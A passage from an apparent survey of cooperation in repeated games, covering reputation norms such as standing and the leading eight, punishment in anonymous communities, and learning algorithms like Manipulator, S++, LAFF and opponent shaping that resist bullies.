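A better repair is to treat Ann's refusal as justified. The rule known as standing does this.

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Help | Good | Bad |

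Under standing, unlike image scoring, a bad donor should help even a bad recipient, because only helping restores the donor's reputation. Standing assigns the same reputations as image scoring, except that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Ann can now refuse Dan, save her point and keep her reputation. Contrite tit-for-tat uses the same rule between two players who keep meeting. Standing extends it to a whole community, so Dan can cheat only until his first refusal becomes known.

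In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule with these advantages. They considered rules that label players good or bad based on the donor's action and both players' reputations. A rule for judging and a rule for acting can be combined in 4,096 ways. Eight of these combinations, now called the leading eight, produce full cooperation and resist any rare alternative when errors are rare and b is greater than c.

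Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. A good donor should also refuse to help a bad recipient, and stays good by doing so. The eight differ in how they treat a good donor who helps a bad recipient (two options) and a bad donor who meets a bad recipient (four options). Stern judging, for example, gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient.

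These results assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each player, even when that opinion is wrong. Shared errors do limited damage. Suppose observers record the wrong reputation 10% of the time, donors who try to help fail 10% of the time, and 10% of refusals look like help. Stern judging is still stable if the benefit is at least 1.54 times the cost, according to the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues.

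Players also need some patience. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), players who learn from experience can sustain cooperation under all eight rules if they always see reputations and give the future a weight greater than c/b.

Refusing to help is a less precise punishment in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) identifies 128 rules that sustain cooperation in public-goods games. All of them let a good player withhold its contribution when exactly one of the other players is bad, although this also hurts the innocent members of the group.

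### When people disagree about who is good

If each player forms its own opinions, one misread action can lead to many disagreements. Suppose Alice mistakenly thinks Bob is bad and refuses to help him. Everyone else thinks Bob is good, so they conclude that Alice is bad and refuse to help her. Alice still thinks she is good, so she sees their refusals as unjustified. As with two players whose records differ, nobody knows which observation was wrong.

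In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated populations in which players saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. Under stern judging, opinions became random, so players were as likely to think well of a defector as of a cooperator. Under judging, another of the eight rules, everyone came to think everyone else was bad.

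A further weakness of four of the rules is that they give a good reputation to a bad player who refuses to help another bad player, so two defectors can restore their reputations by refusing to help each other. When defectors made up a third of the population, players using these rules thought that between 31% and 50% of the defectors were good.

Hilbe and colleagues then let successful strategies spread, with each rule competing against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Only consistent standing did well. It differs from standing in that a good donor loses its good reputation by helping a bad recipient. Even when the whole population used this rule, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

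The problem extends beyond these eight rules. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, proved that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if players' opinions are statistically independent. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is bad and Charlie is watching her. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, which she can't infer from hers. Refusing to help Bob is therefore as risky for her as refusing to help anyone else, so she does best either to help everyone or to help nobody.

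Gossip can solve this problem by bringing opinions closer together. For stern judging with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a 2% error rate, the formulas of Murase and Hilbe imply that the norm becomes stable once others share a player's good opinion of someone about 60% of the time. Stability doesn't ensure much cooperation, though. At that level of agreement, players help only 56% of the time, and they need about 95% agreement to reach 90%.

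Seeing the same events also helps but may not be enough. If everyone watches every interaction and errors are rare, simple standing (another of the leading eight) is stable only if the benefit is less than about twice the cost. With a larger benefit, Alice does better to help even people she thinks are bad, in case others think they are good.

Another solution is to keep finer scores. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), players have scores from −5 to 5. A player's score rises by one for each action an observer approves of and falls by one for each action the observer disapproves of. Players with a score of at least 0 count as good, so one misreading rarely changes whether a player counts as good. The table shows how much of the time populations used each rule, with 5% errors in both cases.

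| Rule | Two reputations | Scores from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 30% | Over 80% |
| Consistent standing | 89% | Over 80% |
| Staying | 24% | Over 80% |
| Judging | 50%, with no cooperation | Almost 70% |
| The four that let defectors restore their reputations | Under 1% each | Low |

The standing, consistent standing and staying rules kept cooperation above 80% with finer scores, even at a 10% error rate. Very fine scores worked less well than moderately fine ones, because a defector with a high score can refuse to help many times before others stop helping it. Finer scores did not fix the four rules that let defectors restore their reputations. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a requirement to those that the leading eight share: a bad player must not earn a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player.

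Forgiveness makes tit-for-tat much more robust, but it is a poor fix here. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested players who use standing but overlook 5% of the actions they would normally condemn. This raised the share of defectors these players considered good from 7.5% to 13.9%. The players also thought slightly worse of each other, because a player who forgives a defector and helps it then disapproves of others who refuse to help. Occasionally helping a player they considered bad, without changing their opinion of it, did less harm and sometimes raised cooperation, but never to a high level.

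A population may also settle into a mixture of strategies. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) found that players who judge others privately can coexist stably with players who help everyone. Hilbe and colleagues also found such mixtures, but defectors could sometimes invade those in which players used the standing or staying rule.

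### Punishing a whole community

Suppose now that there are no records and players can't recognize each other. Ann might meet Bob again without knowing it, so she can't punish him specifically. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation is still possible if players cooperate until they meet a defector and then defect against everyone. Their partners start defecting too, and defection spreads until the player who started it meets only defectors.

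A player keeps cooperating only if it meets another player who is still cooperating, so the share of cooperators is roughly squared in each round. In a group of 100, one defector leaves 99% of players cooperating. The share then falls to 98%, 96%, 92%, 85%, 73%, 53%, 28%, 8% and finally less than 1%. In a group of a million, the same decline takes about 25 rounds.

The delay weakens the threat, because a defector meets mostly cooperators at first. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the discount factor needed to deter permanent defection is 1/2 for two players who always meet each other, about 0.89 in a group of 100, and about 0.965 in a group of a million. These correspond to games lasting 2, 9 and 29 rounds on average.

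Players must also be willing to spread the punishment. A patient player who has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating, since defecting would speed up the collapse. Kandori's solution works if a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector. In 1994 Glenn Ellison found one that works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. All the players see a random signal, which occasionally prompts everyone to return to cooperation. These returns can be made frequent enough that the punishment only just deters a first defection. Slowing a collapse that has already begun is worth less than preventing one, so a player who has met a defector then prefers to defect.

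The shared signal also limits the damage from mistakes. Without it, a single accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. If players make mistakes in 1% of their moves, a group of 100 makes about one mistake per round, so the collapse begins almost immediately. Ellison showed that with the signal, cooperation can remain nearly complete if mistakes are rare enough.

A player who always defects is harder to deal with, because it causes a new collapse each time cooperation returns. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that players in a large anonymous population almost always defect if some of them might be committed defectors and nobody knows how many there are. An ordinary player who defects then looks like one more committed defector, which barely changes how everyone else behaves.

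An agent that follows Kandori's rule, like one that plays grim trigger, can lose at most 1 point before it starts defecting, so it keeps its payoff floor. But the rule reduces cooperation, since the agent can punish a cheat only by defecting against people who did nothing wrong.

### When a new identity is cheap

Many online communities keep good records but let anyone open a new account. A defector can cheat someone, abandon the account and return with a clean record. If members trust newcomers, the defector earns 5 in every round.

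Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in 2001. In their solution, newcomers accept bad treatment from established members. Suppose a newcomer must cooperate in its first round while its partner defects, and everyone trusts it from then on. A player who changes identity after every betrayal alternates between 0 and 5 points and averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping one identity and cooperating. These payoffs follow the same pattern as defecting in every second round against tit-for-tat, and players again need a discount factor of at least 2/3 for the deterrent to work.

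Dues protect the established members as a group. They gain 5 points from each new identity before they can lose anything to it, so they average 2.5 against this player too. But dues also apply to an honest newcomer, which gives up 3 points in its first round. Its partner gains only 2, so the pair loses 1 point.

Friedman and Resnick proved that this waste is hard to avoid. In a large population where players come and go, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium produces much more cooperation than paying dues does. Communities can instead charge for new accounts. With the payoffs used here, a fee slightly above 2 points is enough to deter patient players, but it may keep out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also describe how encryption can give each person a single identity that they can't replace and that doesn't reveal who they are.

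### Leaving a bad partner

Without records, a player can still protect itself by leaving a partner who defects, but the defector can also find someone new. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies this problem in a model that Ratip Emin Berker and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2024. Partners follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if either departs from it, both restart the sequence with new partners. Leaving deters defection only if the defector loses by restarting, so every partnership has to begin with a period of low payoffs, called hazing.

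In the Prisoner's Dilemma, new partners can haze each other by both defecting for a fixed number of rounds before they cooperate. One round isn't enough with the usual payoffs, because a player who defects again in the second round and then leaves for a new partner earns 1 and 5 in turn, an average of 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. After two rounds of hazing, the same plan earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33, so players with a discount factor of at least 0.62 stay and cooperate. Longer hazing can deter less patient players from defecting and leaving, but never those with a discount factor below 1/2.

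This arrangement removes the reward for exploitation but doesn't guarantee an agent its security value. If every partner defects in the third round and leaves, the agent earns 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. With k rounds of hazing, its average in this worst case is k/(k + 1), which is 1/(k + 1) below its security value. To reduce this shortfall to 0.1, it would have to defect for nine rounds with each new partner, earning 2 points less per round than it would from immediate cooperation. That loss is small in a partnership of 1,000 rounds but very large in one of 20.

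Hazing can also burden one partner more than the other. Fleischmann and colleagues describe a symmetric game in which the sequence with the least hazing gives one partner a payoff of 5 and the other 50. They also proved that finding such a sequence is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

Populations may settle on longer hazing than cooperation requires. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied populations in which more successful sequences spread. Cooperative sequences could become established, but populations reached sequences with longer hazing than necessary from a wider range of starting points.

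Leaving can also promote cooperation without an agreed period of hazing, provided that players differ enough. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, also from 2026, Russell and colleagues studied agents that adjust their rate of cooperation according to the rewards they receive. Two agents stay together only if both cooperate. An agent gains c in each round by defecting, while a partner's cooperation is worth b. For interactions of two rounds, the agents learn to cooperate more if

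b × (variance of cooperation rates) > 2c.

If everyone cooperates at the same rate, the variance is zero and a new partner is as good as the old one, so no one has a reason to cooperate to keep a partner. The variance is at most 1/4, when half the population always cooperates and half never does. So b must be more than eight times c, although longer interactions make this condition easier to meet.

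The simulations used b = 3 and c = 0.1. Populations with this rule split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. When agents always stayed with their partners or always changed them, nearly all of them learned to defect. Faster learning helped cooperation start even when all agents began with the same cooperation rate, because random differences in their early experiences made them diverge.

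New partners in this model come from the whole population. In a real market, cooperators who have found each other may stop looking for partners, so those still available are more likely to be defectors. Leaving then hurts a defector more, but it is also riskier for a cooperator.

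## Learning algorithms that cooperate with cooperators and keep a guaranteed minimum

An agent can judge a newcomer with no record only by how it behaves during the game. Tit-for-tat responds to that behavior with a fixed rule, which works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but may work badly in other games. A learning algorithm instead changes its strategy as it gathers evidence about the other player. It can therefore adjust to partners its designer didn't anticipate, but a player who knows the algorithm can choose moves that influence what it learns.

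### Why simple learners defect against tit-for-tat

Many learning algorithms are designed to keep their regret low. Regret is the gap between what an algorithm earned and what a benchmark would have earned. The usual benchmark is the best single move, repeated in every round against the moves the other player actually made.

Suppose an algorithm has cooperated with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and earned 300 points. Defecting against those 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the algorithm's regret is 200 and it learns to defect. Tit-for-tat then defects too, and both players get 1 point per round. Powers and Shoham pointed out in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that defecting in every round is the only way to be certain of avoiding this kind of regret.

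The benchmark goes wrong because it ignores how tit-for-tat would have reacted. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose comparing what an algorithm earned with what the best strategy would have earned if the other players had responded to that strategy. By this measure, the algorithm that cooperated for 100 rounds has almost no regret, since constant defection would have earned only 104. This kind of regret is harder to minimize, but minimizing it led to better cooperative outcomes in experiments with games such as the Stag Hunt.

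### Three criteria for a learning algorithm

In 2004, Powers and Shoham proposed judging learning algorithms by what they earn against three kinds of opponent:

1. **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent in a chosen target class, the algorithm averages within ε of the best response to that opponent.
2. **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, it averages within ε of what it would get in a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. If there are several, the one that pays it least sets the standard.
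3. **Safety.** Against any opponent at all, it averages within ε of its security value.

The algorithm must meet each criterion with probability at least 1 − δ after a learning period that doesn't grow too fast as ε and δ shrink. The learning period of their first algorithm, MetaStrategy, is proportional to 1/(ε³δ), so halving the permitted shortfall, ε, makes it eight times as long.

The safety criterion guarantees a minimum payoff. Whether the other two criteria produce cooperation depends on which opponents the algorithm targets. MetaStrategy targeted only opponents who choose their moves with the same probabilities in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any such opponent, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once. An algorithm can therefore meet all three criteria for these opponents without ever cooperating.

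### How Manipulator combines an offer, a best response and a safe strategy

A year later, Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, extended the target class to opponents whose moves depend on the last k rounds. This class includes tit-for-tat. Their new algorithm, Manipulator, works in four steps:

1. It starts with an offer. It selects an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays its own part. If the other player departs from that outcome, Manipulator holds it to its security value until it returns.
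2. During this period it also tries each of its moves from time to time, and counts how the other player responds to each recent history.
3. At the end of the period, it checks whether the other player seems to follow a fixed rule based on the last k rounds. If so, it plays the best response to that rule. Otherwise, it keeps making its offer if that has earned the payoff it expected, and if not, it plays the best response to the other player's past moves.
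4. For the rest of the game, it switches to its maximin strategy whenever its average falls too far below its security value.

Experimenting lowers the average score only slightly in a long game. If Manipulator cooperates 1,000 times with a constant defector while it learns, it loses 1,000 points, or 0.005 per round in a game of 200,000 rounds.

The learning period can be very long, however, because Manipulator must encounter each recent history often enough to learn the opponent's response to it. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible results, so there are 64 histories of three rounds and more than a million of ten. The target class must also exclude opponents like grim trigger, since a single experimental defection would end their cooperation for good.

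Powers and Shoham tested Manipulator in many types of game. It earned more in self-play than any other algorithm they tried, and had the highest average payoff in nearly every type. The exceptions were the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk and Dove, which resembles Chicken. In these, Manipulator did worse than Godfather, a simpler strategy that only makes an offer and punishes departures from it. Godfather never experiments, so its offer is clearer to the other player, and it waits longer for that player to give in.

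Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) developed another algorithm, PCM(A), to meet the same criteria. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* describes PCM(A) as the only algorithm known by 2010 to meet all three against opponents with limited memory in any repeated game, and introduces a new algorithm, CMLeS, with the same aim.

### S++ and its results with people

S++, which Jacob Crandall introduced in 2014, chooses among a set of strategies called experts. Before play begins, it calculates several ways to share the gains from the game, some equal and some lopsided. For each way, one expert plays its part unconditionally, and another plays the same part but punishes the other player for departing from the arrangement. The set also includes the maximin strategy and an expert that learns the best response to the other player.

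To choose among them, S++ keeps an aspiration level α, the average payoff it currently treats as acceptable. It considers only experts that could earn at least α, follows one of them for m rounds, and records its average payoff R. It then updates its aspiration:

new α = λᵐ × α + (1 − λᵐ) × R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Good results raise the aspiration level and poor ones lower it. S++ tends to keep an expert that meets its aspiration, so it rarely abandons cooperation once both players have settled on it.

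In *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in 144 kinds of two-player game, each lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst result and success in evolving populations. S++ had an average rank of 1.2 and never ranked below second. Manipulator averaged 3.7, generous tit-for-tat 15.3 and win-stay, lose-shift 17.6. Algorithms designed to minimize ordinary regret also did poorly.

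A strategy called Bully, which keeps playing for a split in its own favour, tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games. Many of the other algorithms were learners, which can learn, given enough time, that their best response to Bully is to accept that split.

S++ was less successful with people. Across four games, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people did no better with each other. Crandall and colleagues suspected that the players needed to talk, so they built S#, a version of S++ that exchanges messages. S# chooses from 19 set messages to propose plans, make threats, and praise or forgive its partner. It also favors experts that fit its partner's latest proposal.

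In the last of three studies, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people, because S#'s moves usually matched its messages and it kept cooperating once cooperation was established. Many people later stopped cooperating, and almost always earned less as a result.

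Messages create a new way to exploit S#, since a partner could keep proposing cooperation and then defect. S# therefore gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow their own proposals.

S++ limited its losses well in these comparisons, but no theorem guarantees it a minimum payoff. According to *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), S++ lacks substantial theoretical analysis, and the older S-Algorithm it is based on doesn't guarantee the security value.

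### Why the best response rewards a bully

In the game of Chicken, introduced in the opening section, a bully can gain by playing against an algorithm that adapts. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Insist** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If Ann and Bob take turns insisting, each averages 0.625. Suppose Ann uses S++ and Bob submits a program that always insists. If Ann keeps taking turns, she earns 0.25 when she yields and nothing when she insists, an average of 0.125. If S++ starts with an aspiration of 0.625 and λ is 0.99, its aspiration falls to 0.25 after about 140 such rounds. Yielding in every round, which earns 0.25, then meets that aspiration. Crandall and colleagues saw S++ learn to accept bullying in this game. Accepting bullying is also one of the options that S# calculates in advance, according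 to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, which used S# to control a robot in a block-sharing game.

Yielding is Ann's best response, but it rewards Bob with 1 per round for choosing a program that always insists. Economists call this a Stackelberg outcome, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other adapts to it. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found that a generalized form of this outcome arises when a learner with a strong form of low regret faces an opponent who can play in any way.

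Targeted optimality makes this weakness unavoidable. A bully that always insists is about the simplest opponent a target class could contain. The best response to it earns an average of 0.25, and an algorithm can approach that only by yielding in almost every round, which gives the bully nearly 1. Powers and Shoham acknowledged that MetaStrategy always yields to a bully in games like Chicken.

Manipulator has the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best response to the extortionate strategy from the section on repeated play is to cooperate in every round, which gives the extortionist 3.73. An extortionist that occasionally tries each of its moves belongs to Manipulator's target class, so Manipulator should learn to give it nearly that much.

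Chicken also has no strategy that can both keep the payoff floor and leave exploitation unrewarded. Suppose Bob always insists and Ann yields in a share y of rounds. She averages 0.25y and Bob averages y. To leave Bob with no more than 0.625, Ann can yield in at most 62.5% of rounds, so she averages at most 0.156, which is below her security value of 0.25. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such conflict, because defecting protects a player from a defector and also holds the defector to 1.

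### What LAFF counts as exploitation

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* presents LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), an algorithm that learns from its opponent but does not reward bullies. Its standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, this gives each player 0.625, a gain of 0.375. The players can achieve this by flipping a coin they both see to decide who insists in each round.

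LAFF must also be able to enforce the split. Suppose it can punish a departure for up to K rounds by holding the opponent to its security value. The split is enforceable if

K × (opponent's fair payoff) ≥ K × (opponent's security value) + (gain from departing) + ε,

where ε is a small positive margin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent's fair payoff is 3, its security value is 1 and it gains 2 by defecting. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so LAFF needs two. Chicken needs no punishment, since a player who insists out of turn gets 0 instead of 0.25.

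The definition of non-exploitability has two numbers that the designer can set: a fairness threshold V, usually the agent's own fair payoff, and a margin η for statistical error. It applies to opponents that follow a fixed rule based on the last K rounds and meet two conditions:

- Even the best response to the opponent would earn the agent less than V − η.
- The opponent would average more than its fair payoff if the agent played its maximin strategy.

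An algorithm is non-exploitable if no such opponent can average more than its fair payoff in the long run. Formally, over T rounds and for every c > 0, the opponent's total payoff must fall short of T × (fair payoff + c) by an amount that grows in proportion to T.

A program that always insists in Chicken meets both conditions. The agent can get at most 0.25 against it, and the program would earn 1 if the agent played its maximin strategy, which is to yield. A program that copies the agent's last move is not exploitative, because the agent can average 0.625 against it by alternating between insisting and yielding. A constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not exploitative either, because it gets only 1 when the agent plays its maximin strategy.

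### LAFF's experts and how it detects a bully

LAFF has four experts, one of which appears three times in its schedule. It starts with the most ambitious target and lowers it only when the evidence shows that it is unreachable.

| Order | Expert | What it does | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | Learns the best response | Bully payoff |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Offers the enforceable split that is best for LAFF, and punishes departures | Bully payoff |
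| 3 | Conditional Follower | As above | Fair payoff |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Offers the fair split, and punishes departures | Fair payoff |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | As above | Security value |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | Plays the maximin strategy | None, since it comes last |

The bully payoff is the most that LAFF could get from an opponent who accepts any enforceable split. LAFF runs each expert for a block of H rounds and compares the expert's average payoff with its target. If the average falls short of the target by more than a margin that shrinks as the evidence grows, LAFF moves on.

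A bully could take advantage of an expert that follows or one that plays safe, so LAFF applies a further test to both every √H rounds (every 100 rounds if H is 10,000). The Conditional Follower checks LAFF's own average payoff. If it is below V by more than slow learning could explain, this expert stops learning and plays as the Egalitarian Leader whenever its turn comes. The allowance for slow learning shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. Conditional Maximin checks the opponent's average payoff. If it is too close to the opponent's fair payoff, or above it, LAFF plays as the Egalitarian Leader for the rest of the game.

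Against a constant insister in Chicken, the Conditional Follower finds that it can't earn more than 0.25. It therefore switches from yielding in every round to following the coin, yielding in half the rounds and insisting in the other half. This deters bullying, because the bully averages 0.5 instead of the 0.625 it would get by following the coin too. But LAFF averages only 0.125, half its security value.

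LAFF enforces fairness on its opponents, but it cooperates fairly only with those that demand fairness and exploits the rest. In Chicken, for example, if the opponent simply learns the best response, LAFF aims to insist in every round and earn 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers three types of opponent and sets a benchmark for each:

- Against a player with a fixed rule based on the last K rounds, the benchmark is the best response, provided that it earns LAFF at least V.
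- Against a player that learns the best response to LAFF, the benchmark is the bully payoff if the player accepts any split, and the fair payoff if it insists on fairness.
- Against any other player, the benchmark is LAFF's security value, provided that this player would earn less than its fair payoff, by a margin, if LAFF played safe.

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, LAFF's regret relative to these benchmarks grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). Its average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but a game must be about 1,000 times as long to make the bound on that shortfall ten times smaller. If an enforceable fair split exists, LAFF is also non-exploitable with probability at least 1 − 6δ.

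The proof depends on the order in which LAFF tries the experts. If LAFF stays with an expert whose target is above the benchmark for its opponent, it must be earning close to that higher target, and once it reaches the expert designed for its opponent, that expert earns enough for LAFF to keep using it. LAFF also detects a bully early enough to leave a fixed share of the game for the Egalitarian Leader, against which no opponent can average noticeably more than its fair payoff.

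Because of the condition on the security value, LAFF's payoff floor may not hold against some opponents. In Chicken, an insister would earn 1 if LAFF played safe, so the theorem guarantees LAFF no minimum against an insister. No other algorithm could keep both guarantees in Chicken either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, playing safe means defecting, which holds every opponent to at most 1, so the condition excludes nobody. LAFF therefore keeps its payoff floor in the long run without rewarding exploitation.

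### Tests against bullies and other learners

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* also reports a tournament of eight algorithms in 11 games, with 50 trials of each pairing and 200,000 rounds per trial. In most of the games the two players' positions differ, so an algorithm's results depend on which position it plays. Payoffs in each round ranged from 0 to 1, and the table shows average payoffs over all the games.

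| Algorithm | Bully in the second seat earns | The algorithm earns against it | Bully in the first seat earns | The algorithm earns against it | Two copies earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 and 0.74 |
| S++ | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.75 and 0.76 |
| Manipulator | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.76 and 0.71 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.77 and 0.74 |

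Bullies score highest against Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each move from experience. A bully in the second seat averages 0.61 against LAFF, but its user could have got 0.74 by submitting LAFF instead. This deterrent lowers LAFF's own score by 0.10 in the first seat and 0.12 in the second, compared with what S++ gets against the same bully.

If each user picks one of the eight algorithms, it is an equilibrium for both to pick LAFF. It is also an equilibrium for one user to pick a bully and the other Q-learning, whichever user has the bully. Users who each hope to be the bully could end up with two bullies, which average only 0.48 and 0.44. LAFF may be easier to agree on because neither user has to accept the worse role. In simulated populations where successful algorithms spread, LAFF took over completely, on average across 1,000 runs. The simulations scored each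 algorithm by its average in its worse seat, which favours algorithms that share gains evenly with their copies.

The experiments also show that the theorem's conditions are demanding. In three of the 11 games, LAFF's regret kept growing in proportion to the length of the game against both Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. This was probably because 200,000 rounds were too few and the tests for switching experts were poorly tuned, since their settings came from four other games. In another case, Manipulator tried to exploit LAFF, and LAFF gave up its own payoff guarantee to punish it.

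LAFF can also be too strict. Its follower punishes any opponent that leaves it with less than V, even one that also does badly and so has nothing to gain. Because its standard of fairness is fixed, it can also punish a partner that follows a different but reasonable standard. Norm-adaptive algorithms address this second problem.

### Reciprocity in games too large to tabulate

Manipulator, S++ and LAFF were built mainly for games with a few labelled moves. In a video game or a business relationship, cooperation is a long series of choices, and no single move is "cooperate" or "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) adapted tit-for-tat to such settings in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), first learns a cooperative policy and a selfish policy by playing against itself. Each copy receives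 the sum of both players' rewards while learning the cooperative policy, and only its own reward while learning the selfish one, which amTFT keeps as a fallback.

During the real game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates

debit = (partner's expected total after its actual move) − (partner's expected total after the cooperative move),

assuming in both cases that cooperation continues afterwards. When the accumulated debit passes a threshold, amTFT plays the selfish policy for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.

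Judging moves by their value helps because a partner can often cooperate in several equally good ways. An agent that compared only moves would treat an unfamiliar way of cooperating as a betrayal. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that judging by value was important in tests that included a modified Atari game, which the agents learned from screen pixels.

They proved that a partner who knows everything about amTFT does best to cooperate whenever amTFT does, if the partner would lose enough from a lasting return to selfish play. The theorem assumes perfect estimates of value and does not guarantee amTFT's own minimum. Against a constant defector in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, amTFT with k-round punishments would fall 1/(k + 1) short of its floor, the same shortfall as for an agent that hazes each new partner for k rounds and is then betrayed. A larger α lengthens the punishments, which brings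 amTFT closer to its floor but increases the loss each time it mistakes cooperation for defection.

The method also assumes that all the cooperative policies split the gains in the same way. Otherwise the players must first agree on a split.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents that learn to reciprocate during play instead of switching between two prepared policies. When these agents learned alongside selfish ones, groups of up to five players reached more cooperative outcomes.

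### Shaping what the other player learns

A learner can also treat the other player as a learner, an approach researchers call opponent shaping. An early example is LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. It estimates how its own behavior will change the other player's next update and uses that estimate when updating its own strategy.

Suppose Ann cooperates with probability a after Bob cooperates, and never after he defects. Bob starts by cooperating at random in half of all rounds, and gradually changes that rate in whichever direction raises his payoff. If Ann treats his rate as fixed, rewarding him only lowers her score, so she reduces a to zero. She averages 3 points at first, but Bob learns to defect and her average falls to 1. If she instead sets a to 1, as tit-for-tat does, she averages only 2.25 at first, but Bob learns to cooperate and both end up with 3.

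Shaping can also turn Ann into a bully. If a is 1/2, Bob still learns to cooperate in every round. Ann then averages 4 and Bob 1.5, and no other value of a earns her more once Bob has adapted. An algorithm that maximizes only Ann's payoff would settle on a = 1/2.

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained agents that learned to extort simple learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperated with each other. The earlier method LOLA needed to know the other player's learning rule, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans and colleagues removed that requirement by giving agents a long record of play, from which they can infer how the others learn. These agents also extorted simple learners. When they trained in a group that included both simple learners and agents like themselves, they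 learned to cooperate with each other, because extortion failed against players who were also shaping how they learned.

These methods can reach cooperation without a built-in rule such as tit-for-tat, but they don't guarantee a minimum payoff. Training rewards an agent for a high average payoff against the learners it practises with, which guarantees nothing against a player who learns differently or not at all. A designer could make the agent switch to its maximin strategy, as Manipulator does, but in Chicken that switch would again reward a committed bully.

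Resistance to manipulation over time is a separate property. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies learners against whom an opponent gains nothing by varying its play rather than fixing a strategy. With more than one learner, no fast algorithm can guarantee this in every game unless Nash equilibria can also be approximated quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Such learners could still reward a bully, because a bully's strategy is already fixed. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that there is no general guarantee of cooperation with partners who adapt.

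## What no learning algorithm can guarantee

The simplest obstacle to a general guarantee involves two opponents who behave identically until someone defects: grim trigger and a player who always cooperates.

### Why testing an opponent can be costly

Powers and Shoham point out that no learning algorithm can play the best response to both grim trigger and an unconditional cooperator. The best response to grim trigger is to cooperate in every round, which earns 3 per round, while the best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, which earns 5. An agent can find out which of them it faces only by defecting. If it faces grim trigger, its opponent will then defect in every later round, and the agent will get at most 1 per round.

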